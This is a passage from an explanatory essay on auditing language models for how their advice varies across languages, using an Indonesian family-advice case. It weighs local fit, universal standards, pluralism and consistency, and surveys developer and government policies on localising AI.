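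Even a well-translated question may not measure the same attitude in two populations. According to Didenko and colleagues, Sokolov found that only one part of a widely used index of emancipative values, covering issues such as abortion, is comparable across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, thinks such criticism relies on too strict a standard of comparability. The dispute is about human respondents, so better translations for models won't resolve it.

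### Wordings, repeats and refusals

Asking the same question again adds little if the model nearly always gives the same reply. Didenko and colleagues asked most of their models each question 30 times at temperature 0. If *m* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* is the correlation among them, the number of independent answers that *n* answers are worth is:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

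Asking 225 questions 30 times each gives 6,750 answers, but with a correlation of 0.985 between repeats, they provide only about as much information as 228 independent answers. It would have been better to spend the money on more scenarios, more wordings and both option orders.

The same formula can help plan the Indonesian audit. Suppose the auditors write 12 family situations in five wordings each, and answers about the same situation correlate at 0.3. The 60 prompts then give about as much information as 27 independent ones. If 62% of the Indonesian replies and 41% of the English replies advise deferring to the parents, the margin of error on the 21-point difference is about 26 points, so the result could be chance. With 40 situations, the 200 prompts are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and the margin falls to about 14 points. Comparing the same situations across languages usually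 reduces the margin further.

Auditors should count refusals separately. Suppose that in Indonesian, a model answers all 100 requests about joining a protest and supports joining in 60. In English, it refuses 20 of the 100 requests and supports joining in 60 of the other 80. If auditors count only the answered requests, support is 60% in Indonesian and 75% in English. But the English figure would be 60%, the same as in Indonesian, if the model would have opposed joining in all 20 refused cases, and 80% if it would have supported joining in all of them. Auditors should report the refusal rate and this range.

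Auditors also need to define a refusal carefully. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 replies in which models had not chosen an option. In 95% of them the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, but it still argued for both sides in 63% and for one side in 22%. Only 6% were real refusals. Blank replies should be counted separately, because they may come from a technical fault.

### Local readers and their disagreements

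The readers who grade the replies should come from the population and should not know which model wrote each one. If they read the originals, they will know which language each reply was written in. Bilingual readers could instead grade a sample of the English and Spanish replies translated into Indonesian, mixed with replies the model wrote in Indonesian, though translation may change a reply's tone.

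At least two people should grade each reply in a sample, and the auditors should correct their agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa does this, where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose two readers each mark 10 of 100 replies as telling the user to obey a parent, and they agree on 86 of the 100. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement because both readers say "no" so often, so kappa is only 0.22. The two readers marked only three of the same replies. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, two English readers gave the same grade on a five-point scale 62% of the time and were within one point of each other 90% of the time. Their kappa, which gave credit for near misses, was 0.60.

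Low agreement may mean that the instructions are vague, or that the readers have different values. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators in 14 languages first decided whether an issue has a settled answer or legitimately divides people. On settled issues, an answer had to keep to the accepted position. On divisive ones, it had to include the main perspectives and respect local sensitivities. This helps keep raters from applying one standard to everything, but the first decision is itself a value judgment. One Indonesian reader may think a daughter's right to refuse a marriage is settled, while another thinks families may reasonably disagree about it. The auditors should publish both readers' grades in such cases, because an agreed grade would hide a division in the population.

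### Using a model as the judge

With three topics, 200 prompts per topic, three languages and four models, the requests for help alone would produce 7,200 replies. Local readers could grade a few hundred of them, and a model judge could grade the rest. The readers' grades then show how often the judge makes mistakes, and the auditors can correct for these:

$$p=\frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}}$$

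Suppose the judge marks 12% of the replies as telling the user to obey a parent. On the human-graded sample, it caught 80% of such replies (the true positive rate) and wrongly marked 5% of the others (the false positive rate). The corrected estimate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 93 would tell the user to obey. The judge would catch 75 of them and wrongly mark 45 of the other 907, for a total of 120, or 12%.

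The human-graded sample has to be large enough to pin down the false positive rate. If the 5% comes from five mistakes in 100 replies, the real rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%, which would put the estimate anywhere from 13% down to 1%. A judge that misses many cases makes the estimate even less certain. Einwiller and colleagues counted a free-text answer as authoritarian only if three judges agreed, which kept the false positive rate to 3% but caught only 38% of the authoritarian answers. Each additional percentage point of answers counted as authoritarian therefore added almost three points to the corrected rate, which helps explain the wide intervals in their results.

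The auditors must measure these error rates separately in each language. Suppose 9.3% of replies in both English and Indonesian actually tell the user to obey a parent, but the judge misclassifies courtesy as obedience more often in Indonesian, where its false positive rate is 10%. The judge would then report 12% in English and 16.5% in Indonesian, and the difference would come entirely from its errors.

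The correction can't fix an assumption that the judge, the tested model and the human graders all share. If they share the assumption that an adult daughter's career is hers alone to decide, the judge and the graders will rate advice based on it as neutral. Agreement between judges is weak reassurance for the same reason. Kabir and colleagues used GPT-4o to interpret free-text answers and compared some of its readings with those of Claude Sonnet 3.7. The two agreed with a kappa of 0.81, but both could have missed the same local meaning.

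Involving models in the human grading can add to the problem. Chen and colleagues used five models to check each answer that their annotators had approved, and sent it back to the annotators if at least four models flagged it. The models did not check rejected answers. This review could catch human oversights, but it could also pull the labels towards standards that the models share, which would raise the test scores of similar models.

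One way to look for shared assumptions is to give the judge replies whose assumptions are already known. Indonesian writers could produce 50 replies that treat the job in Jakarta as the daughter's decision alone and 50 that treat it as a decision for the whole family, matched for length and politeness. If the judge labels most of the first group balanced but most of the second group deferential, it is treating the first assumption as neutral.

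### Comparing models and topics

An audit should cover models from several developers, because a result for one model can't show whether others would give the same advice. Products with different names may still behave the same way. Didenko and colleagues found that Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers to all 214 scenarios that both completed, so the 20 models they tested were effectively 19.

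It also helps to test a version of SEA-LION alongside the Qwen model it was built on. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) follows existing guidelines to build a test set for one culture, then checks whether the test set can distinguish models with extra training for that culture from models without it. If both models get the same score in the Indonesian audit, either the extra training didn't change the tested assumptions or the test isn't sensitive enough to detect the change. The planted replies can help distinguish these explanations.

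Auditors should report results separately for each topic. If a model is 20 points more deferential to parents in Indonesian than in English but 20 points less deferential to officials, an overall score for deference to authority would show no difference between the languages.

### What a result can support

Suppose the full audit finds that a model advises deferring to parents in 62% of its Indonesian replies, 41% of its English replies and 45% of its Spanish replies. This supports the claim that language affects this model's family advice, provided the gap remains after the auditor tries a second translation, tests new situations, accounts for refusals and corrects for the judge's errors in each language separately. It does not show that the Indonesian advice is too deferential or that the English advice is not deferential enough.

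To measure how far the model's advice is from that of young adults in Java's cities, the auditors need those young adults' answers to the same requests. They could ask several hundred young adults there what they would advise in each situation. If 55% of the answers recommended deferring to the parents, the model's Indonesian advice would be 7 points away and its English advice 14 points away. A survey on whether children should respect their parents is a poor substitute, because people who value respect may still advise a friend to take the job.

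To show what causes a model's assumptions, an auditor needs an experiment that changes one possible cause and keeps the others fixed. For example, the auditor could give the model the same requests before and after post-training, or after further pretraining on different sets of Indonesian text.

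## Whose assumptions should a model carry?

An audit can show that a model's advice in Indonesian is 7 points more deferential to parents than the advice young Javanese adults would give, but the developer still has to decide whether to close the gap. That decision depends on what a model should do for the people who use it, and people who have thought about this disagree.

### Fitting the local community

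In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) start from the anthropological idea that humans owe much of their success to knowledge that groups build up and pass on over generations. They argue that a very large model acts as a single "super-human" that homogenises this knowledge and erases parts of it. In one of their invented examples, a developer tests a teaching tool with measures that reward individual achievement and competition, then takes it to Indian villages. The tool fails because the pupils there value group work.

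The argument for local fit has three premises. Advice is useful only if it suits the life of the person who will act on it. The norms of that person's community are usually the best available guide to what suits that life. And every model starts from some set of norms, which will be someone else's if they aren't those of the user's community. A model that serves a community should therefore start from that community's norms and depart from them when the user gives it a reason.

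The weak premise is that norms are the best guide. Norms show what the neighbours expect, which may not be good for the user, and the people who benefit from a norm often have the most say in it. If parents customarily decide where their daughters work, a model that starts from that norm has sided with the parents before the daughter has explained herself. Defenders can reply that an adviser who doesn't know the norm can't help her resist it either, because she needs to know the consequences of refusing and which relatives might support her. This is a good reply, but it shows only that a model should know the local norms and take their force seriously, not that it should recommend following them.

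### Common standards

Piper, who claims to be "not a cultural relativist", welcomes the uniform answers on gender. Piper thinks a model is "getting the right answer" when it answers that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son does, and that people who want a sexist model can train one themselves.

On this view, some moral claims are true for everyone, whatever their society believes, and the claim about daughters' education is one of them. A model asked about such a claim should give the right answer even where it is unpopular, so its answer should be the same in every language.

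Critics can accept that some claims are true for everyone and still doubt that a developer can tell which ones. Most of the developers who would choose them live in the societies whose text dominates the training data, where earlier generations were just as confident of different claims. Piper concedes that no society's perspective is neutral, including Piper's own. But a belief's origin doesn't make it false, and support for equal schooling extends well beyond the West. Nearly every state has joined the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, which requires equal access to education. Joining a treaty is weak evidence of what a country's people believe, but it makes the principle harder to call foreign.

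That defence works for a short list of standards. It doesn't apply to questions such as whether an adult daughter should live near her parents, and a developer that treated many of its standards as universal would soon be exporting its own society's customs.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to accommodate people who disagree.

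Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question *x*, the window is the set of all reasonable answers *y*:

$$W(x)=\{\,y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x\,\}$$

An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, such as for safety. The model's reply should cover the full range of reasonable answers. The daughter in Yogyakarta would read the case for taking the job, the case for staying, and perhaps the case for trying Jakarta for a year.

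In steerable pluralism, the user or developer names an attribute, such as a religion, a school of philosophy or a culture, and the model's answer must faithfully reflect it. The daughter could ask for the answer her religious teacher would give. Cultural prompting works this way, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also classes personalisation as steerable pluralism.

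Distributional pluralism requires the model *M* to give each answer as often as people in a chosen population *G* would:

$$P_M(y\mid x)=P_G(y\mid x)$$

If 55% of young adults in Java's cities would advise deferring to the parents, 55% of the model's replies would give that advice. Sorensen and colleagues recommend matching opinions in this way for simulating populations and trying out survey questions. But someone who asked for personal advice would get an answer chosen by chance. The model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and a general model such as ChatGPT has no obvious population to match.

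The argument for pluralism is that thoughtful people who agree on the facts still disagree about many questions of value, and that a developer has no special authority to settle those questions for its users. The model should therefore leave such questions to the user, either by setting out the competing views or by answering from the standpoint the user picks.

The developer probably keeps its authority, because someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer "correct" only if people can conclusively verify it or an overwhelming majority from various backgrounds would agree with it. Piper notes that many people around the world would put a son's education ahead of a daughter's. By this definition, equal schooling is only one reasonable answer, and favoring sons may be another. Pluralists can reply that deciding which views are reasonable gives a developer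 less power than choosing the answer, and that others can dispute the decision if it is published. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest stating how much support each view has, to avoid false balance.

Better training won't remove the need for people to decide what range of views a model should cover. An earlier system, which combined a general model with several community-specific ones and used another model to merge their answers, required that decision. So does *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains one small model to cover the range by itself.

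### The same substance in every language

Piper also welcomes uniform answers because people who use the same models then share one reality instead of living in separate bubbles. This reason supports a different position, consistency, which doesn't depend on the answers being morally right.

One position is that the substance of a model's answer should be the same in every language. Its main premise is that the language of a question is not in itself a reason to judge the same facts differently. A second is that people need to be able to discuss what a model told them with speakers of other languages. The manner of the answer may change, because conventions of politeness differ.

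One objection to consistency is that a user's language is evidence about her situation. A woman who writes in Indonesian about a violent husband probably lives in Indonesia, and a helpline in London is no use to her. A defender of consistency can answer that her location should determine the helpline, whatever language she writes in. An Indonesian speaker in Rotterdam needs a Dutch number, and the model can ask where she is.

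The line between substance and manner is harder to defend because, in Anthropic's business plan example, a difference in warmth alone could change what a user concludes. Consistency also isn't enough to identify the right answer, because a model would be consistent even if it treated the job in Jakarta as the daughter's decision alone in all 20 languages.

### Three test cases

A father in Lombok asks a language model in Indonesian to help him persuade his hesitant daughter to accept a marriage proposal from a respected family. A citizen of a country whose government controls the press asks in the national language whether last month's election was fair. A Basque speaker in Bilbao asks in Basque whether the Basque Country should be free to leave Spain.

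| Position | The proposal | The election | The Basque Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fit | Treat the match as a matter for both families | Start from what most citizens say | Depends on which community counts as local |
| Common standards | She must consent, and she must be an adult | Apply the same tests of fairness as anywhere else | Defend the right to argue for independence, without settling the question |
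| Pluralism | Describe how different families would handle it | Give the accounts of the government, the opposition and observers | Set out the views from full unity to independence |
| Consistency | Same advice in every language, given her age and the local law | Same assessment in the national language and in English | Same account in Basque, Spanish and French |

### The daughter's marriage

If the daughter is 24, the positions largely agree. The model can treat her parents' part in the match as ordinary, ask why she is hesitating, suggest ways for the couple to get to know each other, and make clear that she may refuse. Her right to refuse also has a local basis, since Indonesian law requires both partners' consent. The positions differ if the father asks for a message telling her that a refusal would shame the family. Where such pressure is customary, fitting local norms gives the model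 no clear reason to withhold the message, but a standard of free consent does.

If she is 16, "the local norm" no longer identifies one answer. Indonesian law sets the minimum age for marriage at 19, but parents can ask a court for an exemption, and some villages customarily accept earlier marriage. Overton pluralism has the same difficulty, because marriage at 16 might have enough support to count as reasonable in one district but not in Jakarta. A developer who wants to exclude it everywhere has to impose a common standard.

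### The election, and opinion under censorship

Suppose 80% of the citizens tell interviewers that the election was fair. Some of them may be giving the safe answer. Let *f* be the share who really believe it was fair, and *s* the share of doubters who say it was fair anyway. If everyone who believes it says so, then:

$$\text{published share}=f+(1-f)\,s$$

If 60% of the people who doubt that an election was fair give the safe answer and say it was, a poll will report 80% agreement when the real share is 50%. Researchers can estimate the real share with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "the election was fair", and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.6, about half the second group agrees with the added statement, and no individual has revealed an opinion on it.

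Even a sincere majority may deserve little deference when the press is controlled. A majority's view carries weight partly because people have been able to hear objections and test them, and these citizens have mostly heard one side. This is a reason to discount their opinions only on some subjects. Press control casts much more doubt on what people say about the president than on what they say about caring for a widowed mother.

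Distributional pluralism would be the worst policy in this case, since the model would tell 80% of users that the election was fair. An Overton answer does better if it describes the evidence for each account. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly sets out how the company's models should behave, tells them to give each view attention according to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Under censorship, the official account can be widely accepted but poorly supported by evidence, and the instruction doesn't specify which should count for more.

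Shared standards give the clearest guidance. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic lists three tests for whether someone is gaining or using power legitimately: whether the process is widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the holder to account, and whether the action is open. Anthropic wrote them mainly to stop Claude from helping with illegitimate grabs for power, but a model could also use them to organise an answer about this election. The answer would cover whether the challengers got on the ballot, whether they could reach voters, and whether independent observers watched the count. The citizen chose the standard by asking whether an election was fair. A monarchist may object that elections are only one source of legitimacy, but that would matter if the citizen had asked whether the king may rule.

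Comparing a model's answers across languages helps to catch errors. If scripted news has made the answer in the national language rosier than the one in English, at least one of them needs correcting. The model should go back to the evidence rather than average the two, since the English text might be too harsh.

### The minority, and disagreement among speakers

For the user in Bilbao, the choice of community nearly determines the answer. Spain's constitution declares the nation indissoluble, and a model that fits Spain as a whole would start from that position. One that fits Basque speakers would probably start closer to supporting independence. Common standards don't settle the question, because international law recognises both the self-determination of peoples and the territorial integrity of states.

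Pluralism suits this question best, but its results also depend on which population is polled. Sorensen and colleagues suggest identifying reasonable answers by polling people and setting a minimum level of support. About 2% of people in Spain speak Basque, so if a developer polled the whole country and required 5% support, a view held by every Basque speaker and nobody else would be excluded. Polling Basque speakers separately would solve this problem, and the reply could then include how many people in each group hold each view.

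Basque speakers also disagree among themselves, as young women in Yogyakarta do about jobs in Jakarta. If 70% of a language's speakers prefer one kind of advice, a default based on the majority fails the other 30%, who may have come to a chatbot because their families hold the majority view. A model should treat the group's opinion as a starting guess and let anything the user says about their own views override it. A short question, such as how her family usually settles these things, takes the daughter a few seconds to answer and avoids most of the guessing.

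### Where the positions agree

Supporters of all four positions could agree that a model should get local facts and laws right, follow the user's stated aims within limits, and present disputed claims as disputed. None of the four arguments supports describing a government more favorably because the training data contained many of its press releases. Even the argument for local fit relies on a community's norms being useful to its members, which doesn't justify repeating a government's script.

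Different positions can also apply to different issues. Chen and colleagues, who work partly at the Chinese company Alibaba, judge settled and divisive issues by different standards and also sort issues into global and regional ones. An issue is global if it still matters outside the culture it came from. Slavery would be global and settled, the drinking age regional and settled within each country, and Basque independence regional and divisive.

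This scheme is attractive because it applies common standards, local fit and pluralism to different subjects, but it could go wrong in the election example. Under censorship, the official result looks like a regional consensus, so the scheme could require the model to stand firm on it. If annotators instead call the matter divisive, the answer must cover the main perspectives and also respect local law, which may forbid one of them.

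### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's published policy is closest to consistency. According to *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localisation of ChatGPT may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". The exception is when a law forces the company to leave something out, and ChatGPT must then say in each reply what type of information is missing and why. The citizen asking about the election would at least learn that there was something to look for. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, and the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention localisation.

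Two examples in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec show how a model should answer questions about authority and censorship. If a user asks about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the model should explain why communities value it and mention criticism on human rights grounds. OpenAI considers it a violation to reply that modern courts should probably replace the jirga. If a user asks about Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the 1989 massacre and China's censorship of it. Changing the subject is also a violation.

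The rule about facts doesn't settle the case of the daughter in Yogyakarta, because advice to her contains few facts. The localisation policy says that AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", but doesn't say whether advice in Indonesian may give her parents a larger say than advice in English. On moral questions, the Model Spec tells models to describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, except that they should call violations of fundamental human rights wrong. Its examples of such violations are genocide and slavery, so it is unclear whether marriage at 16 counts. Explaining the document in March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", but deciding which practices violate fundamental human rights requires some adjudication.

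Anthropic says more openly that it isn't yet sure how much of the variation between languages is desirable. Some of it may suit each language's conversational norms, and some may mean that training worked less well in certain languages. Claude's constitution doesn't specify how values should vary, and Anthropic says that settling this would require understanding and weighing the perspectives of the people who speak the languages. That approach is reasonable for deciding how warm Claude should be in Hindi, but it works poorly for deciding what Claude should say about an election whose critics can't speak freely.

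### What governments want

Governments' demands often go beyond tone. OpenAI promised AI "of, by and for the needs of each particular country" when it launched its programme for governments in 2025, but it was unclear how far the company would customise ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). Few people would be troubled by a pilot in Estonia that adapts ChatGPT to the country's curriculum and teaching methods.

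The United Arab Emirates is a harder case. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI is building a version for the government's own use with G42, an Emirati company chaired by the president's brother. One person who worked on it said the country hopes it will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Ordinary users would keep the global version, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer. OpenAI's promise about substance and balance covers products it offers directly to consumers, so a version for officials may fall outside it. The monarchy's line also may not fit local views, because most residents of the Emirates are foreign nationals and it is hard to know what citizens privately think.

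Taiwan's advocates of national AI have a more defensive aim. The digital minister, Lin Yi-ching, argues that a model usually carries the viewpoint and ideology of the country that trained it, and that its servers are subject to the law of the country where they are located. Most countries therefore want their own model, 邱 (2026) reports in *讓你的AI懂臺灣！*. Taiwan News reports the minister as saying that a government centre has tested 163 models on traditional Chinese, knowledge of Taiwanese society and fit with Taiwan's values. The values test uses points on which Taiwanese society has some consensus. This keeps the government from grading models on one party's opinions, but the test therefore can't show how a model handles questions that divide Taiwanese people.

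The artist Wu Che-yu's website, Taiwan.md, publishes articles in traditional characters for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to learn from. In Newtalk's *讓AI讀書算犯法？* (2026), Wu estimates that such text makes up less than 1% of the Chinese that mainstream models train on, and says that a model with a Taiwanese viewpoint would not name Xi Jinping when asked who the head of state is. Copyright law slows the project. The team drops any text whose copyright status is unclear, and Taiwan's Central News Agency brought a criminal complaint, later settled, against a doctoral student who had shared a dataset containing 140,000 of its articles. The agency was protecting its work, but such disputes may leave models with less Taiwanese news to balance the official Chinese text that anyone can copy.

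Countries that build their own models also have minorities. *Taiwan's experience getting a local-language AI past the classroom door* (Thian, 2026) reports that Taiwan's public model, TAIDE, caters for Hokkien and Hakka as well as Mandarin. *Indonesia's Sovereign AI Play* (Osawa) counts Indonesia among the countries most active in building their own AI. A national model there would answer speakers of several hundred languages, some of whom, in western New Guinea, dispute the state's right to govern them. If the Indonesian government decided what such a model treats as legitimate, a Papuan who asked about the 1969 vote would be in much the same position as a Taiwanese user asking a Chinese model about Taiwan.
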